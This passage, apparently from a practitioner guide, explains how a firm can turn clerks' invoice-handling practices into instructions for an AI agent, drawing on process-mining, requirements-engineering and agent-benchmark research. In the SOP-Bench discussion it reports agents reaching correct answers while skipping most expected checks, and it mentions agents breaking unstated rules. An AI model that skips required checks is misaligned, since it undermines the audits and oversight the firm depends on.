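
Machine learning researchers have studied a mathematical version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to infer a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, from behaviour that is assumed to maximise the score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the same behaviour is generally optimal for many reward functions, including one that scores every outcome zero and so makes any behaviour optimal.

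The algorithms therefore need an extra assumption to choose among the candidates, such as a preference for simple reward functions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is harder when the people being observed may be irrational, since any behaviour could be a good way of pursuing one goal or a poor way of pursuing another. Even a preference for simple explanations does not solve this. The habit explanation for the Thursday invoices involves this kind of irrationality, because the clerks would be following a rule that no longer achieves anything.

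The firm can rule out some of the three explanations by checking records of unusual weeks or by asking someone who knows. More records of ordinary Mondays and Thursdays will not help it choose between them.

### Goals that people cannot put into words

Some goals are hard to state even when staff are willing to explain them. A clerk may be good at judging whether a supplier's excuse is plausible but unable to explain how they can tell. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement is lost when someone writes down the criteria.

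They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, software, journalism and fiction, along with real decisions about them, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. For each of 42 prediction tasks they compared three models:

- One used only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether software passes its tests.
- One also used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text.
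- One learned directly from the texts and the decisions, with the criteria's scores as additional information.

The articulability gap is the third model's advantage over the second, and it represents the part of the predictable preference that the written criteria do not capture. In one fiction task, the second model scored 0.665 and the third 0.792, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The criteria captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the third model's improvement over chance.

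Writing more criteria would probably not have closed the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the fiction score from 0.607 to 0.665. The researchers then estimated what undiscovered criteria would add, much as analysts estimate unseen variants, and put the ceiling at 0.668. Better wording and stronger judging models did not close the gap either.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. The gap between the criteria and the predictable preference tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This gap also affected which text a model chose. When the second and third models picked different papers as likely to be highly cited, the third was right 4.4 times as often as the second.

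None of this work was in accounts payable, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that the gap is tacit knowledge. They generated or collected the criteria automatically, so an expert in the field might have written better ones. But similar problems occur in more routine work. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

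The invoice firm can do a rough version of this measurement. Suppose clerks have decided 200 disputes with suppliers. The analyst writes down the clerks' criteria, then has two people decide the same disputes without knowing the outcomes. One applies only the written criteria and matches the clerks' decision in 150 cases. The other, an experienced colleague of the clerks, matches it in 180. The written criteria leave out something that accounts for up to 30 cases, or 15% of the total. This may be judgement, or a fact about certain suppliers that the colleague knows and can state if asked.

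Spangher and colleagues think written instructions will probably be enough for small gaps. For large ones, they suggest training models on past decisions or leaving the judgement to people. Leaving it to people is safer for a firm with only 200 examples.

### When departments disagree

The clerks may have been serving several departments whose goals conflict. Van Lamsweerde describes a common form of conflict, called divergence, in which goals are compatible until a particular condition arises. They then cannot all be met, although dropping any one would remove the contradiction.

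For example, the accounts department wants to pay only after the credit note arrives, and the purchasing department has promised the supplier payment within three working days of the bill. Both rules can be followed if the note takes two days, but not if it takes four. The clerks may have been settling such cases by phone for years without either department knowing that the rules conflict. An agent given both rules would have to break one of them in those cases, and the firm could not be sure which.

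An analyst who settles the matter by splitting the difference can give neither side what it wants. Suppose another supplier gives a 2% discount for payment within 5 days and requires payment within 15. Purchasing wants to pay on day 5 to get the discount, and the treasurer wants to pay on day 15 to keep the cash for longer. Paying on day 10 loses the discount and also gives up the cash five days earlier than necessary.

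Averaging past decisions has a similar fault. If the clerks sided with accounts in 60% of the difficult cases and with purchasing in 40%, that doesn't mean an agent should choose at random in those proportions, or always side with accounts. The clerks may have paid early whenever the supplier threatened to stop deliveries. An average would hide that reason, which is probably the most useful thing the analyst could learn from the dispute.

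The decision belongs to someone with authority over both departments, such as the finance director. The analyst, who has no such authority, should give that person a short record of the conflict:

- each goal, and who holds it
- the condition under which the goals conflict, and how often it occurs
- how the clerks have been settling it, and why
- what each choice would cost

The finance director then adds a decision, a name and a date. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) argue in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* that developers must resolve such inconsistencies sooner or later if the software is to succeed. They don't have to do so at once, because an open disagreement often brings out information that neither side had mentioned. Until the finance director decides, a person should handle any bill whose credit note has not arrived within three working days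 of the bill.

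## Deciding which practices to keep, change or drop

Once the firm knows what a practice is for, someone still has to decide what the agent should do about it. There are five options, illustrated here with the clerks' calls to the warehouse:

- *Copy it.* The agent asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived, as the clerks do.
- *Standardise it.* Clerks differ in what they accept as proof, so the firm picks one rule for everyone.
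- *Forbid it.* The agent may never pay on the warehouse's word alone.
- *Leave it with people.* A clerk makes the call, and the agent waits for the result.
- *Redesign the process.* The warehouse records each delivery in the system on arrival, so nobody has to call.

Making no decision usually amounts to dropping the practice, because an agent is unlikely to follow one that its specification omits.

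### Assessing a deviation in five steps

Conformance checking doesn't show whether a departure from the written procedure is good or bad. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) sets out five questions for judging this. The analyst stops as soon as one answer is enough to decide.

1. *Is the log wrong?* A logout with no earlier login is probably a recording error, so the analyst filters it out.
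2. *Is the model wrong?* The model may contain a mistake or be out of date. The analyst filters out the deviation and can correct the model.
3. *Is this a justified exception?* The model may not cover this type of case. For example, a tax payment has no purchase order. The cause may also be outside the organisation's control, such as a supplier's problem. The analyst filters out these cases too.
4. *What is the impact?* The analyst groups similar deviations and weighs four factors: compliance with rules, the outcome of the process, its performance (time, cost and quality), and how much harder the deviation makes the process to plan and monitor. Risks that haven't yet materialised count as well. If the overall impact is neutral, the analyst ignores the deviation.
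5. *Is a response worth its cost?* If so, the organisation adopts a positive deviation or prevents a negative one. If not, it ignores the deviation.

In one of the researchers' examples, someone closes a customer's invoice without recording a payment. The log and the model are both correct, and nothing about the case justifies the omission. Skipping the step saves time, but the company may never get its money, so the impact is negative. The company can prevent this cheaply by having the software block anyone from closing an unpaid invoice.

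Grohs and colleagues built the framework from 32 papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers. Eight other practitioners then applied it to deviations in fictional companies. None found a factor missing, and several said analysts easily overlook the early questions. But Grohs and colleagues did not test whether people who use the framework reach the right answer, so it is better supported as a checklist than as a way to reach a decision.

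The framework was designed to improve processes that people will keep running, so it needs three changes for a handover to an agent. First, an analyst can filter out justified exceptions because staff already know how to handle them, but the agent needs them in its specification. Otherwise it may wait indefinitely for a purchase order for a tax bill, which doesn't have one. Second, if the analyst ignores a neutral deviation, staff will carry on with it, but the agent will probably drop it. Third, the framework weighs compliance against other factors, so an unlawful practice could pass if it saved enough time. The firm should check the law first and rule out any practice that breaks it.

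### The obstacle behind a workaround

Identical deviations can have different causes, which the framework leaves out. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) partly fills this gap, drawing on more than 300 articles. In this account, people notice an obstacle to some goal, think of ways around it, and weigh the benefits against the drawbacks and risks, including the chance of getting caught, before deciding whether to use a workaround. The consequences may affect them or people elsewhere. Alter doesn't assume that the goal is the organisation's or that the workaround is honest.

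An analyst can use this account to ask whether the agent will face the same obstacle. Hospital and factory staff often share one login because logging in repeatedly wastes time. An agent doesn't have that difficulty, so the firm can drop the practice. In another organisation, the software could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier gave them something free. An agent would have the same problem until somebody fixed the software. Staff at a community college counted records by hand because they didn't trust the computer's totals. An agent that relies on those totals would need a similar check.

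Knowing whose goal a workaround serves also helps in deciding whether to keep it. Alter cites a study of stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s. After payment began to depend on the diagnosis, the share of patients with the more severe, better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%. More careful coding may explain some of the rise, but such a large increase after a change in payment is suspicious. An agent trained to copy the most common diagnosis would then have learned to choose the better-paid one.

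Workarounds can begin as improvisations lasting minutes, become routine within weeks, and turn into official methods over months or years. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a set of case studies, found that this last step can happen where an organisation has suitable governance. Elsewhere, a quick fix may stay in place. Operators in one factory grew so used to a temporary manual method that they stopped engineers from removing it, and the factory never got the full benefit of its new machine.

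Alter developed the theory to fit the examples, and many of the original accounts were too brief to confirm every step. The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting questions than for predicting which workarounds will do harm.

### Comparing good and bad outcomes

In deviance mining, an analyst labels each case in an event log as good or bad, for example by whether it finished on time, and software searches for patterns that distinguish the two groups. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) compared several versions of the method on six datasets. In hospital and insurance processes, complex patterns of steps predicted outcomes hardly better than counts of how often each step occurred.

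The researchers put the software's best score for such variable processes at around 80%, meaning that, given one good case and one bad case, it ranks them correctly about four times in five. It scored about 94% on one small log of 276 insurance claims.

A practice may accurately predict a problem without causing it. Among emergency patients with chest pain, a large number of nursing progress notes was the strongest predictor of a slow visit. But nurses probably write more notes because a patient stays longer, so banning the notes would save little time and might harm patients.

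Rare practices are also easy to lose. Nguyen and colleagues discarded patterns that occurred in fewer than a quarter of cases, so their settings would exclude a check that clerks make on 3% of invoices. An analyst can lower the threshold but may then find more coincidences. But if clerks always make the check when it is needed, the log has no cases that show what happens when it is skipped.

### Hammer's case against automating the old process

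These methods assess existing practices, but Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, argued that companies should first ask whether the process makes sense at all. Many were using computers to speed up work they had organised around paper, which Hammer called "paving the cow paths". Often nobody had designed the process; staff had improvised it, and their successors had inherited it.

Hammer's best-known example is accounts payable at Ford. In the early 1980s the department employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers hoped that new computer systems would cut that number by about 20%. Then they learned that Mazda did the same work with five people. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as large as it should be.

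Ford's clerks compared 14 items across the purchase order, the receiving document and the invoice, the same three documents as in the office Suchman studied. They spent most of their time on mismatches. Ford's solution was to stop using invoices:

1. The purchasing department enters each order in a shared database.
2. When goods arrive, a receiving clerk looks for the order. If there isn't one, the clerk sends the goods back.
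3. The computer matches three items (the part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepares the cheque.

Ford needed 75% fewer staff where it introduced this process. An AI agent added to the old process could have investigated mismatches faster, but the new process prevented most of them.

The redesign depended on discovering a rule that nobody at Ford had ever stated: "We pay when we receive the invoice." Hammer also wanted the redesign team to learn what each step was for, including whether a manager's signature was a control. This advice is more careful than the article's subtitle, "Don't Automate, Obliterate". But Hammer ran a consultancy that advised on such projects, and the account of Ford gives no figures for wrong payments before and after the redesign.

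### Where the 70% failure rate comes from

Critics of re-engineering often claim that 70% of projects fail. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* traces this to a 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy. Their "unscientific estimate" was that 50 to 70% of organisations that tried re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they intended. Bain's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* turned this into a flat statement that 70% of projects fail, and attributed it to Hammer. A company that aimed to halve its costs but cut them by only 30% would be counted in the original 50 to 70%, though few people would call it a failure.

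Hammer wrote in 1995 that re-engineering has no inherent success or failure rate. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published versions of the claim that 70% of organisational change initiatives fail and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. There were many re-engineering projects to study. Balachandran, in *Business Process Reengineering*, cites a 1994 survey in which 69% of American companies had one under way.

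Research on information technology offers better evidence, though it doesn't give a success rate either. Studies cited in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that such technology raises productivity mainly when organisations change how they work at the same time. This supports Hammer's general point, but doesn't mean that a company should redesign its work from scratch.

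### When a blank sheet is dangerous

A safeguard looks much like waste when nobody has recorded its purpose. Even one whose purpose is known may be dropped to save labour, as contact with employers was under Robodebt. Ford's redesign may also have removed a safeguard when it eliminated invoices. An invoice states what the supplier says it is owed, so it gives the buyer an independent check on the price. If someone at Ford entered too high a price, there would be no invoice to check it against, and the supplier might not complain.

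Whether to redesign depends on the process:

| Redesign looks better when | Keeping the steps looks better when |
|---|---|
| Staff mostly correct errors that the process itself creates | Staff mostly judge problems that come from outside |
| Someone can explain nearly every step | Several steps have no known purpose |
| Mistakes appear within days and the firm can reverse them | Mistakes are rare, costly or slow to appear |
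| One manager has authority over every department involved | Suppliers or other departments would also have to agree |

*AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) proposes simulating several redesigns, with and without AI, and comparing them with the existing process. It makes sense to include a version without AI because a simpler rule may give the firm most of the benefit. But a simulation leaves out any safeguard its designers don't know about.

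### Firms that reorganised work around AI

The best recent evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning. It tested the effect of showing firms how others had reorganised production around AI. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* explains that every startup received access to AI models and technical training. A random group also studied these examples, while the rest attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

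The firms that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup is unlikely to double its sales. Startups also have few old practices to lose, and a short programme is unlikely to reveal a safeguard that is needed only once in several years.

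Demirer and colleagues offer a reason why adding AI one step at a time may achieve little. In their model, a person has to check AI's output before a human takes over again, but consecutive AI steps need only one check at the end. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job perfectly, and a clerk does the second in one minute. If each check takes two minutes, the job takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 minutes of human time.

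If AI does all three steps but gets the second wrong one time in five and has to start again, the average time is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 minutes. The firm saves time by giving AI a step that the clerk does better. This works only if the final check catches the errors. If the clerk used to phone the warehouse during the second step, the finished payment could look correct even though nobody made the call.

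In data on American occupations and documented business processes, the researchers found that the steps people use AI for tend to be next to each other. That fits the model but does not show that the firms involved made more money.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful AI projects, studied mainly through interviews. Of these, 61% had followed at least one failed attempt, and participants often said that the earlier attempt had applied AI to a broken workflow. One logistics company that handles over 100,000 invoices a year first had to clear up 750 templates, most of them redundant. Because the sample contains only successes, it cannot show how often redesign works.

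Reorganising work around AI can also slow it down. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers using 2025 tools worked 24.3% faster when they fitted AI into their existing workflow, but 17.7% slower when they handed it whole tasks, largely because they had to check and debug its output.

None of these studies compared redesigning an established process with simply adding an agent to it. Little research explains how to carry out such a redesign, according to *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that factories got the larger gains from electricity only after rebuilding their production around it, which took decades. Firms can at least experiment with agents more cheaply than they could with earlier technologies, because changing an agent's workflow doesn't require a new building.

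### Sorting the three invoice practices

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, makes the business owner of a process responsible for its redesign and involves the people who use it, along with quality or compliance staff. In the invoice firm, the owner is the finance director. Suppose the interviews and records have confirmed that the clerks hold the supplier's invoices to wait for the credit note. The firm might then decide as follows:

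| Practice | Decision | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding invoices until Thursday | Change it: pay once the credit note arrives, with a person handling late notes | The day of the week was only a means of deducting the credit | The finance director, because purchasing has promised prompt payment |
| Phoning the warehouse | Keep the check now, and later have the warehouse record deliveries on arrival | It prevents payment for goods that never came | The head of accounts for the check, and the finance director for the redesign |
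| Splitting between two budgets | Standardise it with an approved list of suppliers and proportions, and leave new suppliers to people | The clerks' private spreadsheet may be out of date | The two budget holders, or the finance director if they disagree |

The clerks should see these decisions before they take effect, since they are the people most likely to spot a missing exception.

### Copying a bad habit

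Frequency is a poor reason to copy a practice. Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for any charge over $10,000 to a single budget, and some clerks split an $18,000 invoice into two $9,000 charges to avoid waiting for approval. In the event log, this looks the same as a legitimate split.

An agent that copied the habit would look accurate when compared with the clerks' past decisions, because it would closely match them. If 150 of the 400 split invoices have charges between $9,000 and $10,000, and almost none have charges just above the limit, that is a warning sign, and the finance director should ask an auditor to look at those invoices before approving the list of splits.

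Bias can be just as hard to see in an average. One company in the study by Pereira and colleagues failed at its first attempt to use AI for recruiting, partly because it had not accounted for bias. An analyst can look for bias by comparing similar cases across groups. In the invoice firm, the analyst could check whether clerks pay small suppliers later than large ones on the same terms. If they do, the firm needs a reason it would be willing to defend to those suppliers.

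### Deleting a rare safeguard

The opposite mistake is to drop a practice because it rarely matters. Suppose a clerk confirms every change to a supplier's bank details by phoning a number already on file. There are 20 such requests a year, one in 200 is fraudulent, and a successful fraud costs $80,000. The calls prevent an expected loss of 20 × 1/200 × $80,000 = $8,000 a year, for a few hours' work.

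If the firm drops the calls, there is a 90% chance of no fraud in the first year. Payments will be slightly faster, and the manager who made the change will seem to have been right. Before a fraud happens, the firm will notice the risk only if someone looks for signs of it, such as a supplier asking why its details changed, or old notes of calls that stopped a payment.

People are especially likely to disable a safeguard that produces many false alarms. Alter describes an AT&T switching station that handled communications for New York's airports, where warnings about battery power had been disabled because of false alarms. When the station's power supply failed, the missing warnings helped turn a manageable fault into one that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

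## Writing the agent's instructions

Once the firm has decided which practices to keep, someone has to write those decisions into the agent specification. The manager's first version had an objective, five steps, a payment limit and one rule for unmatched invoices. A fuller version has six parts:

| Part | What it tells the agent | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, with the reason for it | What should be true when the work is done, and why | Goal models and interviews |
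| Fixed limits | What must never happen, whatever the case | Law, company policy, and practices the firm has forbidden |
| Normal path | What to do with an ordinary case | The written procedure and the common variants in the event log |
| Known exceptions | The cue that marks each one, and what to do about it | Rare variants, interviews and observation |
| Information to obtain before acting | Which facts to establish, and where to find them | The calls, emails and private spreadsheets that staff rely on |
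| Escalation | When to stop, and which role takes over | The process owner's decisions |

Each exception needs a cue, because without one the agent has no sign that it is missing something and won't look for it, as the PRAXIS study showed with coding agents. A usable cue is one like "this supplier is on the split list" rather than "the invoice seems unusual". Escalations should go to a role, such as the head of accounts, rather than a named person, who may be on holiday.

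*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a different template, used for instructions at Yahoo, with seven components: intent, procedure, tools, metadata, governance, continuations (where to go next) and validators. Validators are small programs that check the agent's work against the company's standards, and the invoice firm could benefit from them. But the template has no separate place for exceptions or for facts to establish first.

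Writers often leave out limits on what an agent may do. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, which found that only 14.5% specified governance or security constraints. This omission is serious because agents often broke unstated rules in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

### Steps or rules

A procedure lists what to do and in what order. Declarative rules state only what must or must not happen, and leave everything else open. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, use eight standard types of rule, including these five:

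| Type | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | B can happen only after A | Pay only after matching |
| Response | If A happens, B must follow | After asking the warehouse, record the answer |
| Not succession | B can't happen after A | Never pay an invoice after rejecting it |
| At most once | A can't happen twice | Pay each invoice once |
| Not co-existence | A and B never happen in the same case | Never deduct a credit and also claim it as a refund |

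Rules give an agent more freedom than a procedure does. If receipt comes first and payment last, the rule "approve before posting" allows three orders for the remaining steps, while the firm's procedure allows only one. The agent can also phone the warehouse at any point without breaking a rule. But an agent could follow all five example rules by leaving every invoice untouched, so the instructions need an objective as well as rules.

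Experts seldom describe their work in this form. Norouzifar and colleagues have a language model convert a plain description into rules and ask the expert about anything ambiguous. They designed this method to improve process models drawn from event logs, but an analyst could also use it to draft an agent's limits.

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested a very strict way of giving an agent a procedure, in which software withholds each step until the agent reports on the previous one. The study compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, in 15,475 runs with four open-weight models. The tasks came from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a collection of business procedures written by experts, with simulated tools and known answers.

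When the prompt contained the whole procedure, agents often reached the right answer but skipped much of the work. In a task that involved vetting business customers, 31 to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs in which the agent made fewer than half of the expected checks. Giving agents one step at a time cut this share to between 0 and 8%. Skipped checks would matter to a firm that must prove it made them, even if every answer were right.

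Across 12 kinds of task, the share of runs with at least half of the expected tool calls rose with single steps from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. That standard is lenient, and when Schabert and Peters required every expected call, two of the larger models did slightly worse with single steps. Neither measure is precise, because the benchmark doesn't list exactly which calls each task needs.

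Single steps also lowered the accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and runs cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Accuracy fell most in procedures with many branches, where an agent needs to look ahead. It dropped 21.6 points in classifying videos and 14.0 in one procedure for detecting referral fraud.

An agent that sees one step at a time can't compensate for a badly written procedure either. In pilot runs of a customer-service task, the procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Because the software had recorded each step, another AI agent could find the fault and reorder the checks within a minute. The new order reduced the accuracy loss from 14 points to 4.

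A fixed sequence therefore suits work that runs the same way each time, particularly if an auditor wants evidence of each step. Rules suit work whose steps depend on the case, like the building permits, almost every one of which followed a different sequence. Schabert and Peters did not test declarative rules, so the advice on rules rests more on judgement than on evidence. The invoice firm can use both, with a short sequence for ordinary invoices and rules for what must never happen.

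### Turning a failure into a question

A rule for the normal case doesn't show where it stops working. Li and Zhao propose a way to find that boundary:

1. State a judgement that could be wrong, and the kind of case it applies to.
2. Describe a case in which it held.
3. Recall a real case in which it failed.
4. Find the variable that explains the difference.
5. Turn that variable into a question to answer before acting.
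6. Act, then use the result to confirm or correct the rule.

The rule "if there is no delivery note, ask the warehouse" worked for a delivery of paper, because the warehouse could count the boxes, but failed for the cleaning contractor, because there was nothing to count. The relevant difference is whether the firm bought goods or a service, so the agent should check which one the invoice is for. It can usually tell from the purchase order, and if it can't, it can ask a person that specific question.

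The failure has to be a real incident. "The rule fails when the warehouse can't confirm delivery" only restates the rule in reverse. A real incident usually differs in several ways from the cases where the rule works. The cleaning invoice, for example, is also monthly and comes from a different supplier, so the analyst may need more cases to tell which difference matters.

Li and Zhao relate the method to four gaps in the instructions that organisations give AI:

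| Gap | What is missing | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the rule stops working | Asking the warehouse is no use for services |
| Runtime value | A fact about the present case | The agent knows that delivery matters, but not whether these goods arrived |
| Responsibility | Who must find or judge that fact | The warehouse for goods, the manager who ordered the work for services |
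| Learning | Whether a failure moves a known boundary or reveals a new variable | After a wrong payment, the firm adds "be careful with contractors" and never asks what was different |

The responsibility gap is the most useful for writing escalation rules. Li and Zhao would have the agent hand over a case when it can't reliably establish a fact that the decision depends on, so the person receives a specific question along with the case. An agent told only to "send complex cases to a person" has to guess which cases are complex.

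Nobody appears to have tested the method. Li and Zhao propose five hypotheses and a study in which people or AI systems would work with either the original rules or the expanded ones. Their paper includes a small program, but it only shows that the notation can distinguish a failed case from one with a missing fact. They accept that it would count against the method if it made rules longer without improving decisions, or if analysts could not agree on the variables. They also warn that staff may stop reporting failures if the records can be traced to them, so the firm should record the case without the clerk's name.

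### Generating agents from records

Some researchers have tried to automate most of the writing. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, built a pipeline that turns a software project's history into working agents:

1. Download the project's record of reported issues, code changes and users.
2. Sort the code changes by purpose, such as a new feature or a repair, using labels that developers put in their descriptions.
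3. Assign each contributor one role.
4. Split the event log by role.
5. For each role, draw a process graph, look for declarative rules, and have a language model describe the work in plain language.
6. Have an AI coding system turn these results into agents.

When applied to Commitizen, an open-source project with 21,488 events over eight years, the pipeline sorted 589 users into eight roles and produced five agents. One of the agents handles new issues by asking for missing details, finding duplicates and suggesting labels.

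The process graph, which determines each agent's tasks, leaves out any activity or link between activities that occurs fewer times than about 2% of the role's total events. People who reported issues generated 16,037 events, so the graph would omit something they did 300 times. In the invoice firm, 10,000 invoices with five steps each produce about 50,000 events, so the threshold is around 1,000. The only sign of a split invoice is one posting directly after another, which happens 400 times a year. The filter would remove that link, and nothing in the graph would then lead the agent to split an invoice.

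The declarative rules have a similar weakness. A pattern could become a rule even if it held in only half of the cases, so a common habit could be turned into a limit. Six of the eight roles contained only one type of activity, which left too little variety for informative rules.

Bala and colleagues tried the agents on three issues as a basic check, and the software sent each issue to a suitable agent. They also had ten students and researchers rate written specifications for four roles on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 for how clearly the specifications stated what information the agent needed, but only 2 for how clearly they stated when the agent could act alone and when it had to wait for approval. The technical writer's specification had a median of 1.5 on the second measure.

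These were opinions about documents, from people who were not practising engineers on the project. The low score still makes sense, because an event log records what people did but not what they were allowed to do, so it can't supply the limits or the escalation rules. The pipeline is a reasonable way to draft the normal path if someone lowers the filter and a person writes the rest.

### Whether written instructions help

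*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents with and without written guidance. The guidance comes as skills, which are folders containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts or examples that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, first without skills and then with skills that people had selected. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested 19 models on questions about simulated orders, with and without a step-by-step procedure from supply-chain experts.

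| Test | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, average of all 18 combinations | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| SkillsBench, best result (GPT-5.5 in OpenHands) | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| SkillsBench, office tasks | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| SkillsBench, finance tasks | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| SupChain-Bench, GPT-5 | 35.7% | 84.7% |
| SupChain-Bench, Claude 4 Opus | 26.5% | 34.7% |
| SupChain-Bench, GPT-4o | 20.4% | 16.3% |

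All 18 combinations in SkillsBench did better with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. In SupChain-Bench, 17 of the 19 models improved. GPT-4o declined by about four questions and Kimi K2 by about two, assuming a set of 98 questions, which fits most of the benchmark's percentages. Many models stopped before the end of the procedure, which helps explain why some gained so little.

Both tests probably overstate what a firm would gain. Guan and colleagues scored agents on whether they retrieved the same information as a program that followed the procedure, which favours an agent that has the procedure. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that in most skill tests someone has picked the right skill for the task, whereas a working agent has to choose from a library of skills. It proposes a test to measure the difference, but so far describes only the design.

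Current agents would probably score higher in both columns. Scores from other papers are hard to include here because the task set has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that its results on the current 87 tasks can't be compared directly with those on earlier versions.

A firm still needs to test agents on its own work, even when better models are available. In SOP-Bench, where every agent has the procedure, the best score ranged from 58% for vetting business customers to 100% for registering patients. Claude 4 Opus averaged 72.4% in one set-up, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.3%.

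Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before starting, which lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. Part of the reason was that the agent never opened the skill in 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined in two of the harnesses. Some skills also contained errors stated with confidence. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from a method in which the agent works out its own procedure. Perhaps an agent can do this when it can find what it needs through its tools, but it can't write down that a supplier sends a credit note on Wednesdays unless it can learn that somewhere.

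### Whether longer instructions are better

More detail helps if it changes what the agent does. Schabert and Peters rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures and raised one model's success rate from 60.8% to 82.6%. They used "must", "should" and "may" to separate requirements from recommendations, but in early trials these words had almost no effect by themselves. The effective version also named the tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and covered unusual cases. About four percentage points of the gain came from runs in which the model skipped most of the process.

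Real procedures often lack this kind of detail. Nandi and colleagues give the example of a patient registration procedure from a Texas university, which requires staff to verify the patient's insurance at two separate steps but doesn't explain how to do this or why they must do it twice.

General documentation seems to add little. In SkillsBench, scores rose by about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skill documents, 14.5 points on tasks with longer ones, and only 0.7 points on tasks with the longest. They rose by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more skills, compared with 18 or 19 on tasks with fewer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the longest group had five tasks and SkillsBench did not test short and long versions of the same instructions. Differences between the tasks may explain the results.

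Instructions can also make results worse. Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. When Li and colleagues examined such cases, they found skills that prescribed one correct method without stating when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. This finding gives some indirect support to Li and Zhao's idea of recording where a rule fails.

Studies of the instruction files that developers keep in software projects have had mixed results. Bakal cites one in which the files cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they reduced success and raised costs by over 20%. Bakal attributes the harm to unstructured files, which is plausible, though neither result is a direct test of it.

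Unneeded tools can distract an agent as much as unneeded text. Nandi and colleagues gave an agent 26 tools for labelling video, and it succeeded 20.8% of the time. When it had only the six tools the task required, it succeeded 37% of the time. The invoice agent should therefore have access only to the systems it needs, which is also safer.

The writer can test each sentence in a specification by asking which invoice the agent would handle differently without it. If there isn't one, the writer can probably cut the sentence.

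### Cases that nobody has seen

Some invoices won't fit the instructions. Li and Zhao estimate how many with the same arithmetic as the rule for when to stop interviewing. If T cases in a row have revealed no new variable that matters, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/T)

For 300 invoices this is about 1%, so a firm that handles 10,000 invoices a year could still have 100 surprises. The formula only works if the cases are independent, the process doesn't change, and staff report failures. If staff have stopped reporting them, the instructions will look finished when they aren't.

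The safest default for an unfamiliar case is for the agent to ask. To keep work moving, it can still take reversible steps without asking, such as drafting a match or requesting a missing document, because neither commits the firm to anything. The firm may never recover a payment, so the agent should ask before making one unless the amount is below a limit based on the cost of a question.

Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour takes three minutes to answer a question, so each question costs $2. About 3% of invoices are unfamiliar, and a mistake costs $200 on average.

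| | Unfamiliar invoices | Familiar invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 300 | 9,700 |
| Chance of a mistake if the agent doesn't ask | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected cost of mistakes | $6,000 | $1,940 |
| Cost of asking about all of them | $600 | $19,400 |

Asking a clerk about every unfamiliar invoice saves ten times what it costs. Asking about every familiar one as well brings the total to 40 questions a day, or two hours of the clerk's time, and the added questions cost ten times what they save. A clerk who gets that many questions may also stop reading them carefully. If half of the mistakes on unfamiliar invoices then got through, the firm would lose another $3,000 a year.

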